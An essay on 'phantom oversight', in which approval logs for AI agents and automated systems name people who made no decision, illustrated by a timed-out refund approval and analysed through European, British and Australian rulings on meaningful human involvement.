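# Recording whether a human actually decided: oversight logs, automatic approvals and AI agents

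## How a log can name a person who made no decision

An oversight record is a stored entry stating that a person approved, rejected, changed or reviewed an action or decision. Hospitals and public agencies keep such records wherever software helps make decisions, and so do companies that run AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to take actions such as sending email or moving money. A common safeguard is to make an agent stop and ask a person for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which sorted research papers and products by how they let people control agents, found such prompts in 15 production systems and four plugins. Only limits on an agent's scope were as widespread in industry. An approval prompt can leave a record that names a person as having answered it, and some of these records are false because nobody answered.

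A constructed case shows how this can happen. A company lets an AI agent handle customer complaints. At 14:32 the agent proposes to refund a customer €4,800. The amount is above the agent's limit, so the workflow sends the proposal to a manager, J. Meyer, who is away from her desk. The workflow waits 15 minutes, applies "approve" and pays the customer. The log then holds this entry:

```
action:       refund
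amount:       EUR 4,800
status:       approved
approved_by:  j.meyer
approved_at:  14:47
```

Nobody forged the record. When the workflow opened the request, it stored Meyer as the person supposed to answer. When the timer ran out, one piece of code set the status to "approved". Another, which fills the "approved_by" field whenever a request reaches that status, copied the only name on the request. Each step would look reasonable to the programmer who wrote it. Together they produced phantom oversight, an oversight record that attributes a decision to a person who made no decision in that case.

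### What readers infer from a name

Most people who read the entry will never see the workflow behind it. They have a name, and they infer the rest.

An auditor who samples this refund is checking a control that requires a manager's approval for payments above a limit. The entry shows an approval, so the control appears to have worked. That inference assumes the manager made the decision. Diana Mugambi (2026), a guest columnist for Compliance Week, wrote that assurance and compliance frameworks have relied for more than two decades on the assumption that people make the material decisions.

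A court may take the name in the log as evidence that somebody decided and of who is responsible for the decision. American medical billing makes this link between name and responsibility explicit. *Authentication of medical record documentation*, a compliance article for cancer clinics, explains that the signature identifies the billing practitioner and the owner of the work.

The people affected infer that someone looked at their case. If the preset outcome had been "reject", the customer would have been told that a manager had turned her down. She might reasonably have given up then, even though no one had yet considered her complaint.

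The entry also matters to Meyer, because it is evidence against her if the refund turns out to be fraudulent. Passi and Singh (2026) call people in her position "moral crumple zones", an existing term for people who are better placed to absorb the blame for a failure than to prevent it. Their primer, *The Oversight Fallacy*, is based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents.

### What counts as a decision

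Whether the entry is false depends on what counts as a decision. Under a workable definition, a person decided a case if she had the case before her, could have chosen otherwise, and performed an act that selected the outcome.

The request sat unopened in Meyer's inbox, so she did not have the case before her, and nothing she did selected the payment. She was free to press "reject", which arguably met the remaining condition, but she did not know there was anything to reject, and having an opportunity to act is different from acting.

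The definition is deliberately minimal. A person can meet it without being well informed or thinking hard, whereas legal tests of meaningful human involvement require more. It also excludes some choices that people would ordinarily call decisions. Suppose that Meyer reads the request, knows about the timer, and lets it run because she is happy with the refund. The definition doesn't count this as a decision, because she did nothing. The exclusion seems justified, since her choice leaves the same record as if she had been absent, and a manager who is happy with a refund can always press the button.

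A log may use a single word, such as "approved", for four different things.

- Deciding: Meyer looks at the complaint, considers a full refund, a partial refund or none, and picks one.
- Assenting to a proposal: the agent suggests €4,800 and she says yes.
- Setting a rule in advance: in January she lays down that refunds under €5,000 to long-standing customers may go through.
- Not objecting: the proposal reaches her and she does not respond.

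Deciding and assenting both meet the definition, as long as she could also have said no, but they differ in who shaped the outcome. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) separated the two in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), the original tables divided the work into functions that included getting the options, selecting an action, approving it and starting it. Johnson and colleagues warn that whoever gathers the options may hold more power than whoever chooses among them, if the gatherer can filter the options and the chooser has no way of knowing what else was possible. If an agent shows Meyer a €4,800 refund and leaves out that company policy also allows a €300 voucher, it has made a good part of the decision for her.

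Setting a rule is a decision about a class of cases, and Meyer may have made it before this complaint existed. If she only failed to object, that doesn't show she considered the complaint, because she could have been on a plane and not seen it.

Sheridan and Verplank are better known for a ten-step scale of automation, which runs from a human doing everything to a computer that ignores the human. The difference between two neighbouring steps explains what went wrong with the refund. In the condensed version that most later authors reproduce, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion "if the human approves", while at level 6 it gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". If the human doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The company's rule that large refunds need a manager's approval describes level 5, but its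 workflow ran at level 6.

Even level 6 implies more oversight than Meyer had. In the fuller wording that Johnson and colleagues reproduce, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", which they point out implies that the person is following what the computer does. Meyer was not. For her, the system ran at level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the human, or at level 8, where it informs the human only if asked.

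Johnson and colleagues criticize the scale as a general theory of how people and machines work together, partly because later researchers applied it to whole systems. Its original title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". An approval record concerns such a step, so the scale suits it better than most of the things people have applied it to.

### Seven routes to a false entry

The timer is only one way for Meyer's name to end up on an outcome she did not choose.

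A *default* is the outcome a system applies when nobody chooses another. For example, Meyer's form opens with the "approve" box ticked, and a nightly job submits every open form under her name. Defaults are also an ordinary setting in Microsoft's identity system, Entra, where reviewers confirm who should keep access to what. If reviewers miss the end date, the system applies whichever option the administrator chose beforehand, which can be to approve, deny, or "take recommendations". The last option follows a rule. Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks* gives the example of recommending removal for anyone who has not signed in for 30 days. Using a default doesn't have to falsify the record. For reviews of Entra roles, Microsoft shows a results page with separate columns for who reviewed and who applied the result, which leaves room for a distinction that a log with a single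 name column cannot record.

A *timeout* occurs when a waiting period ends and the system applies a preset outcome, as in the refund case. Keka's *Why would a level of approval get skipped*, a help page for personnel software, describes a setting that approves and skips a level if the approver does nothing for a chosen number of days. The setting does not apply to the final level, so a request cannot pass every level through timeouts alone.

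Some agent designs distinguish a missing response from an approval. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), an approval request can end as approved, rejected or timed out, and a timeout leads to termination or a hold. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. A person's answer, an expired timer or a new policy signal can each resolve a suspended action. A person's approval changes the stored state, and the software then evaluates the action again rather than releasing it directly. A log that kept only the result of that second evaluation would not show what prompted it.

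A *fallback* applies when a component fails or the system cannot reach a reviewer. Suppose the messaging service is down, so a refund request never reaches Meyer, and the error handler returns "approve" to keep refunds from piling up. Keka has a separate setting for missing approvers, which skips a level if the approver has left the company, is not registered in the software or lacks the assigned role. If a log fills in approvals from the organisation chart, it could record an approval by someone who had already left.

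A log can also record a *standing permission* as if it were a new decision. In March, Meyer ticks "do not ask again" for refunds to one wholesale customer. In June the agent refunds that customer €4,800, and the log records her name with a June timestamp. American hospitals similarly use standing orders, which let staff begin certain treatments without waiting for a doctor's individual order. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires hospitals to document each use as an order in the patient's record, and requires the practitioner responsible for the patient to authenticate it. The practitioner signs for a specific patient, but may do so after the treatment, when the signature can no longer affect whether it is given. An accurate record therefore needs both the standing order and the later signature, each with its own time.

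A *bulk signature* is a single approval that is logged as many. Meyer returns on Friday to 212 open refunds, selects them all and presses "approve" once, and the log gains 212 entries in her name. Whether an entry reflects a decision on that refund depends on whether she had the case in front of her, and a line in a scrolling list hardly counts.

*Another actor* may use the person's account. Meyer's assistant knows her password and clears the queue while she is on leave. The assistant may well have decided carefully, but the entries name Meyer. CGS Medicare's *Medical Review Signature and Attestation Guidelines* forbid even two practitioners in the same group to sign record entries for each other. The other actor can also be a program. In *How to implement auto approval functionality for sequential approvers*, a post on Oracle's customer forum, a user wanted a level of approval to pass automatically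 after a number of days. The user tried to have a timer perform the "Approve" action through an API user, an account for software, but got an error message. Had it worked, the timer would have performed the same action as a human approver, and a reader could have told them apart only by recognising the account name.

Finally, the workflow can record the *wrong status*, whatever people did. Suppose Meyer presses "reject" and a programming error stores "approved". Real examples tend to be less dramatic. In *Time out using ASK for Approval Due date*, a question on the forum of the workflow company ServiceNow, Gezahegn set a two-minute limit and expected unanswered approvals to change to "No Longer Required". They stayed at "Requested", and a reply explained that the timeout does not update the approval record. On the forum of SailPoint, which sells software for managing access rights, the title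 of one thread describes a more misleading error: *Access Request shows as completed upon expiry*.

A log can also hide a decision that a person did make. In one Tyler Technologies product, "auto-approved" means that another user approved the step (*What is Auto Approval in Workflow Approvals*), so an auditor who took the label literally would disregard a real human decision. Even when the log shows the correct status, the system may not follow the person's decision. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found four public workflows, built with the automation tool n8n, that carried out the protected action after a person had chosen "Reject".

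Help pages and forum questions are modest evidence. They show that people can set up ordinary office software in these ways, and that some want to, but not how often false entries occur. Most of these settings would not make the log misleading if the entry named the timer or the rule.

### Phantom oversight and rubber-stamping

Suppose instead that Meyer was at her desk at 14:47 and pressed "approve" four seconds after opening the request, as she had with the previous ninety. This is rubber-stamping, in which a person acts, by clicking or signing, without judging the case. The log entry would be identical, but this time it would be true. By the definition above, Meyer made a decision, though a poor one, because she had the refund on her screen, could have refused it, and selected the outcome with her click.

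Phantom oversight and rubber-stamping have different causes, though people usually complain about them together as oversight that exists only on paper. Phantom oversight comes from how software assigns outcomes and names, and a programmer can remove it, whereas rubber-stamping comes from the conditions people review under. Microsoft, announcing a product meant to help, describes access reviews as "often a checkbox exercise", in which long lists with little context lead reviewers to rubber-stamp. Passi and Singh find a similar weakness in agent software. They say a person can intervene usefully only if she knows what the system can and cannot do, can observe what it is doing, and has some control over it. The builders they studied put most of their effort into the moment of intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

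The two also differ in what a record can establish. Whether anyone pressed a button between 14:32 and 14:47 is a question about an event. The software can record a click, with its time and session, and it can record when a timer expires. If the log stores which of these triggered the refund, a reader with grounds to trust the log can tell whether it was a click or the timer. There may still be doubt about who clicked, but that is also a question about an event, and other records, such as door passes or a second login step, can help answer it.

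A log cannot record what Meyer thought about the refund, only circumstantial evidence of whether she judged it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats this as a classification problem, because if a person's approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its configuration indicates. To check, it suggests looking at how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen showed them the consequences. It also suggests inserting materially wrong proposals, with the action blocked, to see whether reviewers notice.

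Review times and runs of approvals can look the same whether or not the reviewer made a decision. Four seconds is too short to read a forty-page file, but it may be enough for a refund whose facts fit on two lines. A manager who took ten minutes may have spent nine of them on the phone. Ninety approvals in a row could mean that the reviewer has stopped reading or that the agent makes good proposals.

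## European rulings on whether a person was really involved

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan can have such an effect, as can closing the account a driver uses to earn a living. The article allows these solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still request human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

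Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so it does not apply if an employee took a real part in closing the driver's account. This gives organisations a reason to put a name in the log. The driver may also lose a right to an explanation if an employee was involved. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reads this as covering only solely automated ones. In the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) criticises that reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. Metikoš adds that Austria's data protection authority granted a request for such information in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

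In joint guidelines last revised in February 2018 (WP251), the EU's data protection regulators wrote that a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Their example was someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result. To count, a person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Meyer's four-second click was a decision in the minimal sense, but it might well fail this test.

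WP251 also tells controllers to record the degree of human involvement and the stage at which it takes place. This record is part of the impact assessment, in which an organisation describes risky processing before it begins. Meyer's company could write there, in good faith, that a manager approves every refund above the limit. The assessment would describe the intended process but not what happened at 14:47.

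### Uber's review team

Uber and a group of its drivers went to court in Amsterdam over this gap between a described process and an individual case. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts for fraud, accusing them of posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, or of manipulating the app to pick out expensive rides before accepting them. The drivers said a computer had made the decisions. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021) reports Uber's reply that software only flagged possible fraud. It said a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and two of the team's employees had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone.

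In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account and found that there had been meaningful human intervention. The drivers had not contested the account, and *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven. Uber therefore did not have to show what two employees had done with any particular driver's file. Because the court found that people had decided, it also denied the drivers information about the algorithm. Gellert and colleagues called the case clear-cut because a whole team took the decisions, so they too seem to have found a description of the procedure convincing.

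A month later the same court reached the opposite result in a separate case. It ordered Uber to reinstate drivers within a week because it could regard their dismissals as solely automated, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. This was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not take part in the proceedings. Neither ruling is good evidence of what Uber's reviewers did, because the drivers in the first case did not challenge Uber's account and Uber gave no account in the second.

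The drivers who had lost in March appealed, and this time the Court of Appeal examined Uber's account. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the ruling, Uber claimed that one or more people from a Risk team in Kraków had investigated each case manually after receiving a fraud signal. The court held that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had had no personal contact with the drivers and had not heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the Risk team had talked to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and only then decided whether to close the account permanently.

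All of this missing evidence concerns whether the review could have changed the outcome. Records of drivers whom the team had cleared after a conversation would have helped, because they would show that reviewers did not always follow the software's signal. A log showing two employees' names beside each deactivation would not have shown this.

Several accounts of the ruling go further than the court did. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an EU agency's database entry, and the drivers' union ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* both report that the court found the reviews were only a symbolic act. According to WageIndicator, the court found that Uber had failed to show the reviews were more than symbolic. That finding would still hold if someone in Kraków had read every file carefully but left no proof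 of it.

The court ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors had gone into the decisions and how much weight they carried overall, although it rejected one driver's request. It ruled that Uber could not use trade secrets as a reason to withhold all information. The District Court later found that Uber had not complied with the order for two of the drivers, and the union's figure of €584,000 comes from that finding.

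The same courts ruled on Ola, a competing ride-hailing company. Ola's computers deducted money from drivers for rides they classed as invalid, and in 2021 the District Court ordered the company to explain the main criteria. It refused similar requests about other systems, such as the one that assigned trips, because the drivers had not proved that these affected them significantly enough. On appeal, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the court held that Ola had wrongly rejected the drivers' requests for information. In the 2021 rulings, Ola had to explain penalties that its computers imposed, while Uber, which had described a team of reviewers, did not have to explain its deactivations. Other organisations might therefore describe human reviewers to avoid having to explain their decisions.

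In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022, including temporary blocks for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. CNIL, the French regulator that had passed on the original complaint, describes the finding in *Automated decisions* (2026) as a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber is appealing and disputes part of the finding. It told Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

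That disagreement is about events, so a trustworthy log of what triggered each deactivation could settle it.

These cases cannot show how common phantom oversight is. Courts hear only the disputes people bring, and a driver who believes that a person turned him down has less reason to sue under Article 22. Judges also decide on what the parties present, which is why the Uber deactivation case could have two outcomes from the same events. A regulator can ask for internal documents and relies less on the parties' arguments, but it also chooses its cases.

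### When the score counts as the decision

The Uber judges asked how much the reviewers had contributed. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has final authority on what the GDPR means, instead asked which step in the process was the decision.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It explained the method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

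The Court interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the referring German court's finding that a poor score almost always led to refusal. It also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to hand over the information it held about the score, and the lender generally would not have that information.

After *SCHUFA*, whether Article 22 applies to a loan refusal depends on how closely outcomes follow the score. An accurate record that a bank employee refused the loan does not settle this, because a single log entry cannot show the pattern. If Meyer accepts the agent's proposal in 99 refunds out of 100, a customer could argue that the proposal was the real decision, even if Meyer really clicked to accept it. The Court did not say what percentage would make reliance "strong", or discuss the possibility that a reviewer usually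 agrees with a system because the system is usually right.

The argument about a gap in protection is weaker when one organisation holds both the score and the final decision. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court nevertheless applied *SCHUFA* to such a case that same month. The country's public employment service wanted to use an algorithm to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work, with advisers having the final say. The advisers' formal authority to depart from the algorithm did not settle the matter, and the court sent the case back for findings on whether their choices would depend decisively on the score.

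In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that handing over a formula would not be enough. A general description of how the system is supposed to handle cases would not obviously meet that standard. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions, so a company can try to avoid it by showing that a person decided.

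National authorities and courts have continued in this direction. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists an Austrian decision against automated credit-scoring indicators in September 2025 and a German judgment two months later that ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers. As PPC Land describes them, these cases were about scores, and none depended on whether a named reviewer had done the work.

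### What a ticked box proves

Two other rulings of the Court of Justice are closer to the false entry in Meyer's log, although both are about consent. In *Planet49* (C-673/17), from 2019, a company ran an online lottery whose entry page had a box already ticked to allow cookies, small files that track a user's browsing. The Court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent. A user may not have read the text beside the box, or even noticed it, so in practice nobody can establish objectively that she agreed.

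*Orange Romania* (C-61/19), decided in 2020, concerned a telecoms company that kept copies of customers' identity documents. Its paper contracts contained a clause stating that the customer had been informed and had consented. In some cases, sales staff had ticked the relevant box before the customer signed. Customers who objected to the copying had to say so in writing on a separate form. The Court held that the company had to demonstrate active consent, and that a signed contract with such a clause did not do so if staff had ticked the box, if the terms could mislead customers about whether they could refuse, or if the extra form unduly affected their freedom to object.

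The factual reasoning in *Planet49* applies well to approvals. When a default or a timer approves a request, the stored value is the same whether Meyer agreed or never saw it. In *Orange Romania*, a person did sign, but the signature could not prove a statement that somebody else had filled in. A bulk signature over 212 refunds raises a similar doubt about each refund.

The legal rule applies less well to a manager's approval. The GDPR defines consent as a clear affirmative act and requires the controller to demonstrate it, but it has no equivalent rule for such approvals. The consent rule also protects people who are making decisions about their own rights, whereas Meyer is using authority that her employer gave her. The employer can generally attach whatever conditions it likes to that authority, including a rule that refunds go out if no manager objects within 15 minutes. A refund under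 that rule may be valid, and the two judgments give no reason to undo it, but they do give a reason to doubt the log entry recording that Meyer approved it.

### Changes in Britain and proposals in Brussels

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since replaced its version of Article 22. The new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They allow solely automated decisions more widely if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

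The new law also defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It does not define meaningful involvement in general, but it does require considering how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations that treat particular kinds of case as having, or lacking, meaningful involvement.

The reform makes automated decisions lawful in more cases, so organisations have less reason to claim falsely that a person reviewed them. They still have some reason, because claiming human involvement lets them avoid the safeguards.

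The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of that guidance, says the reviewer should be trained to understand the system, take the relevant data into account and have the authority to alter the outcome. The ICO expects this for every decision an organisation makes about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Meyer's signature on Friday would therefore not count as meaningful involvement in rejections that had gone out on Tuesday.

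The ICO then asks organisations to keep a record of "how the human was involved in the decision". This goes beyond the description of the process that WP251 called for. It also requires more than a log of names, statuses and times, which doesn't describe what the person did. A companion chapter, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes involvement before a decision from intervention after someone challenges it. A log with a single "reviewed by" field would mix up the two. In the same chapter, the ICO asks for a record of how the reviewer handled the challenge and recommends an audit trail that shows the key decision points and the factors considered at each. The ICO says organisations "should" do these things, and its guidance generally reserves "must" for legal requirements.

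The draft is also relevant to standing permissions. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and its software applies the rule, the ICO considers a human to have made the decision. But it says that designing or building an automated system does not count as meaningful involvement. The distinction depends on whether the software evaluates personal information or only applies a simple rule. Meyer's January rule on refunds looks like the card example if the system only checks the amount and how long the person has been a customer. If an AI agent also judges whether the customer's story is credible, the refund depends on an evaluation that Meyer has not made.

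Employers seem to overestimate how involved their staff are. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that when the ICO looked at automated recruitment tools, most employers thought the tools only supported human decisions. The evidence it saw indicated that, in practice, the employers were using them to make solely automated decisions. This evidence is useful because it does not come from litigation, and it suggests that many inaccurate claims about oversight are sincere.

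The guidance does not appear to be final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and a new body, the Information Commission, took over its functions on 30 September. In mid-November, *AdTech 3.0* (Information Commission's Office, 2026), a report on advertising, still listed "forthcoming AI and ADM [automated decision-making] guidance products" among the new regulator's next steps.

The EU has not changed its own Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would have turned the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. They would also have clarified that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. Member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council, moved away from this. A draft compromise from early 2026 appears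 to have removed the change, and the digital rights group EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By June the file was moving to the European Parliament, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) expected the Council to deliver less reform than the Commission had wanted. The EU's AI Act has separate logging duties, but Article 22 is still the provision under which European courts examine whether a person was really involved.

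### Who has to prove it

If a driver says that a computer closed her account, the company says that an employee did, and the evidence is evenly balanced, one side still has to lose. There is a good argument that it should be the company, though each of the argument's premises can be challenged.

The argument starts from the claim that Article 22 is a ban. It is worded as a right, but in *SCHUFA* the Court of Justice called it a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it. A company that uses software to make significant decisions about people must therefore comply even if nobody complains. The objection is that a ban does not normally determine who must prove a breach. Under Article 150 of the Dutch code of civil procedure, a party usually has to prove the facts it relies on, unless a special rule or fairness requires otherwise. Under that rule, a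 driver who relies on Article 22 would have to prove that the decision was solely automated.

The GDPR may contain such a special rule, because it makes controllers responsible for demonstrating that they process personal data lawfully. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a controller sued for damages must prove that its security measures were appropriate. By the same logic, a company that claims to comply with Article 22 because people make its decisions should have to prove that they do.

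A company could object that this is circular, because it has to demonstrate compliance with Article 22 only if the article applies, and that depends on the fact in dispute. But the company has to process data lawfully either way, and if no exception covers an automated decision, the decision can be lawful only if a person was involved. This answer seems sufficient when a regulator investigates. It is less secure when a driver sues for an explanation under Article 15, because her right to one depends on the decision having been automated.

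The company's better access to evidence is another argument in the driver's favour. It employs the reviewers and runs the software they use, while she may have seen only a message saying that her account is closed. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that a bank customer could learn when and why employees had looked at his data, though generally not who they were. A driver might use that right to discover that nobody opened her file before the deactivation, but if the company's log is false, the information she receives will be false too.

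The remaining premise is that the company should have to prove a person was involved, because it is the one asserting this. A lawyer for the company would say that it is only denying the driver's claim, and that a party does not have to prove a denial. Dutch courts can take a middle way by requiring the party that holds the information to back up its denial in detail, which gives the other side something to test without shifting the burden of proof.

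The 2023 Uber ruling is consistent with either approach. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Dutch law blog, include the unanswered question of whether one of that day's appeal judgments partly reversed the burden of proof. The answer would matter in a close case. If Uber only had to give details, a specific account with examples might have been enough to put the burden back on the drivers, but if it had to prove human involvement, it would lose whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. The Court of Justice has not decided the point for Article 22.

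On balance, the company should carry the burden of proof rather than the driver, mainly because only the company can create the evidence. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) quotes a similar view from the ICO, that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

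Such a rule would count against a careful reviewer who agrees with a good system and writes nothing down. In response, companies might also add a checkbox that says "I have considered all relevant data", which a hurried reviewer can tick as easily as pressing "approve". A court would learn more from a note containing something that was not in the software's output, or from a record of a call to the driver.

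## Australian and American rulings on whether anyone made the decision

In 2018 the Australian Taxation Office won a case by arguing that its employee had made no decision, even though a taxpayer had a letter that appeared to contain one. Uber, by contrast, told European judges that its employees had made its decisions.

### A letter its sender had not read

Joseph Pintarich had filed several years' tax returns late. By November 2014 he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. As the Federal Court of Australia recounts in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich told Celantano by phone that he could borrow the money, and asked for the terms in writing to show his bank. According to Celantano's note of the call, Pintarich would pay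 the tax itself in full while the office considered waiving the interest.

Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name and sent it on 8 December, before Celantano had read it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano could not explain afterwards how the sentence about interest got into the letter. Pintarich's bank lent him the money after seeing the letter, and he paid on the last day. The office kept pursuing him for the remaining interest, and in May 2016 it agreed to waive only part of it.

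Pintarich argued that the letter was already a decision to waive the interest, so the office could not decide again. All three appeal judges accepted his reading of the letter, but two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay but had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. Nobody suggested that the Deputy Commissioner named on the letter had considered the interest either.

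The majority took this test from a refugee case in which a tribunal member had signed his decision the day new submissions arrived. Nobody in that case doubted that he had made up his mind, and the dispute was about whether he could still change it. Moshinsky and Derrington saw no reason not to apply the test to tax as well, though they accepted that it might not suit every issue.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had made a decision by that test. Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong, and the official signs without checking. A court order that fails to express what the judge intended is likewise still an order until someone corrects it. Kerr thought it would undermine administrative law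 if officials could disown what they had issued by pointing to what they had been thinking. He also noted that the bank might have made a loan it would have refused without the letter.

The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters. They expected such cases to be rare, and said an agency would usually need evidence that its letter did not reflect a conclusion. Kerr doubted that such cases would be rare, because software was taking over more of this work. He thought the expectation of a human mental process behind each decision might soon be out of date.

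The majority seem right about what happened. Celantano's note predated the letter and supported his account, so the court did not have to rely only on what he said after the dispute began. Kerr has the better argument about who should bear the cost, since the office chose the template and Pintarich had no way of knowing that nobody had read the result. A court could in principle hold an agency to its letter without finding that anyone had made the decision. The judges asked Pintarich's lawyer about contract and estoppel, a doctrine that can stop people from going back on statements that others have relied on. But Pintarich had not raised either at trial, and the court refused to let him add them on appeal because the office might have called different evidence if he had raised them earlier.

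Celantano is also a hard case for the minimal definition of a decision used for Meyer's refund. He had the request before him, could have granted or refused it, and typed the details that produced the letter, but it is less clear whether he "selected" a waiver. It seems reasonable to add to the definition that a person selects an outcome only if she could tell, from what was in front of her, that her act would produce it. For example, if Meyer presses a button labelled "send reply" that also releases €4,800, she has not approved the payment.

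Sladen Legal's *Pintarich* (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal on 17 October 2018 because it saw insufficient prospects of success. This left the ruling in place without endorsing the majority's reasoning. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) called the refusal a missed opportunity. Sladen Legal thought the outcome also hurt the tax office, because taxpayers would now be unsure what to make of its automated letters. Huggins's *Addressing Disconnection* (2021), a study of how Australian governments automate decisions, later quoted Kerr's remarks on automation.

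### Statutes that attribute a computer's output to an official

If every decision needs a mental process, a program working alone cannot make a decision, and a benefit claimant might have nothing to appeal against. Australia's parliament has dealt with this in some areas by treating a computer's decision as an official's. Section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* lets the Secretary, who heads the responsible department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which count as the Secretary's. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953*, in AustLII's copy, does much the same for action by a minister or department head, and lets the responsible person replace the computer's decision with a different one.

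These clauses create a legal fiction, something the law treats as true for a particular purpose whether or not it is. Under section 6A, a decision counts as the Secretary's even if the Secretary has never heard of the claimant, much as the log attributes a refund to Meyer. The section is a public rule about who is answerable for the decision, and it doesn't imply that the Secretary read anything. The log entry "approved_by: j.meyer, approved_at: 14:47" is a claim that Meyer approved the refund at that time, and there is no published rule from which a reader could learn that this may not have happened.

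But a claimant who receives a letter in the Secretary's name probably hasn't read section 6A and may assume that an official considered her case. If the department's own records store only "Secretary", even an auditor who knows the statute can't tell whether a person or a program decided. That entry would be ambiguous rather than false, as Meyer's is, but the auditor couldn't learn what happened from either. The statute states its fiction openly, but a record that relies on it is misleading unless the entry also identifies the program. British social security law avoids the difficulty by letting a computer make the decision, provided that an officer is responsible for operating it.

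Meyer's company could use its own honest fiction by publishing its timeout rule and logging "approved under the 15-minute rule; responsible manager J. Meyer". She would still be answerable for the refund, but nobody would think she had looked at it.

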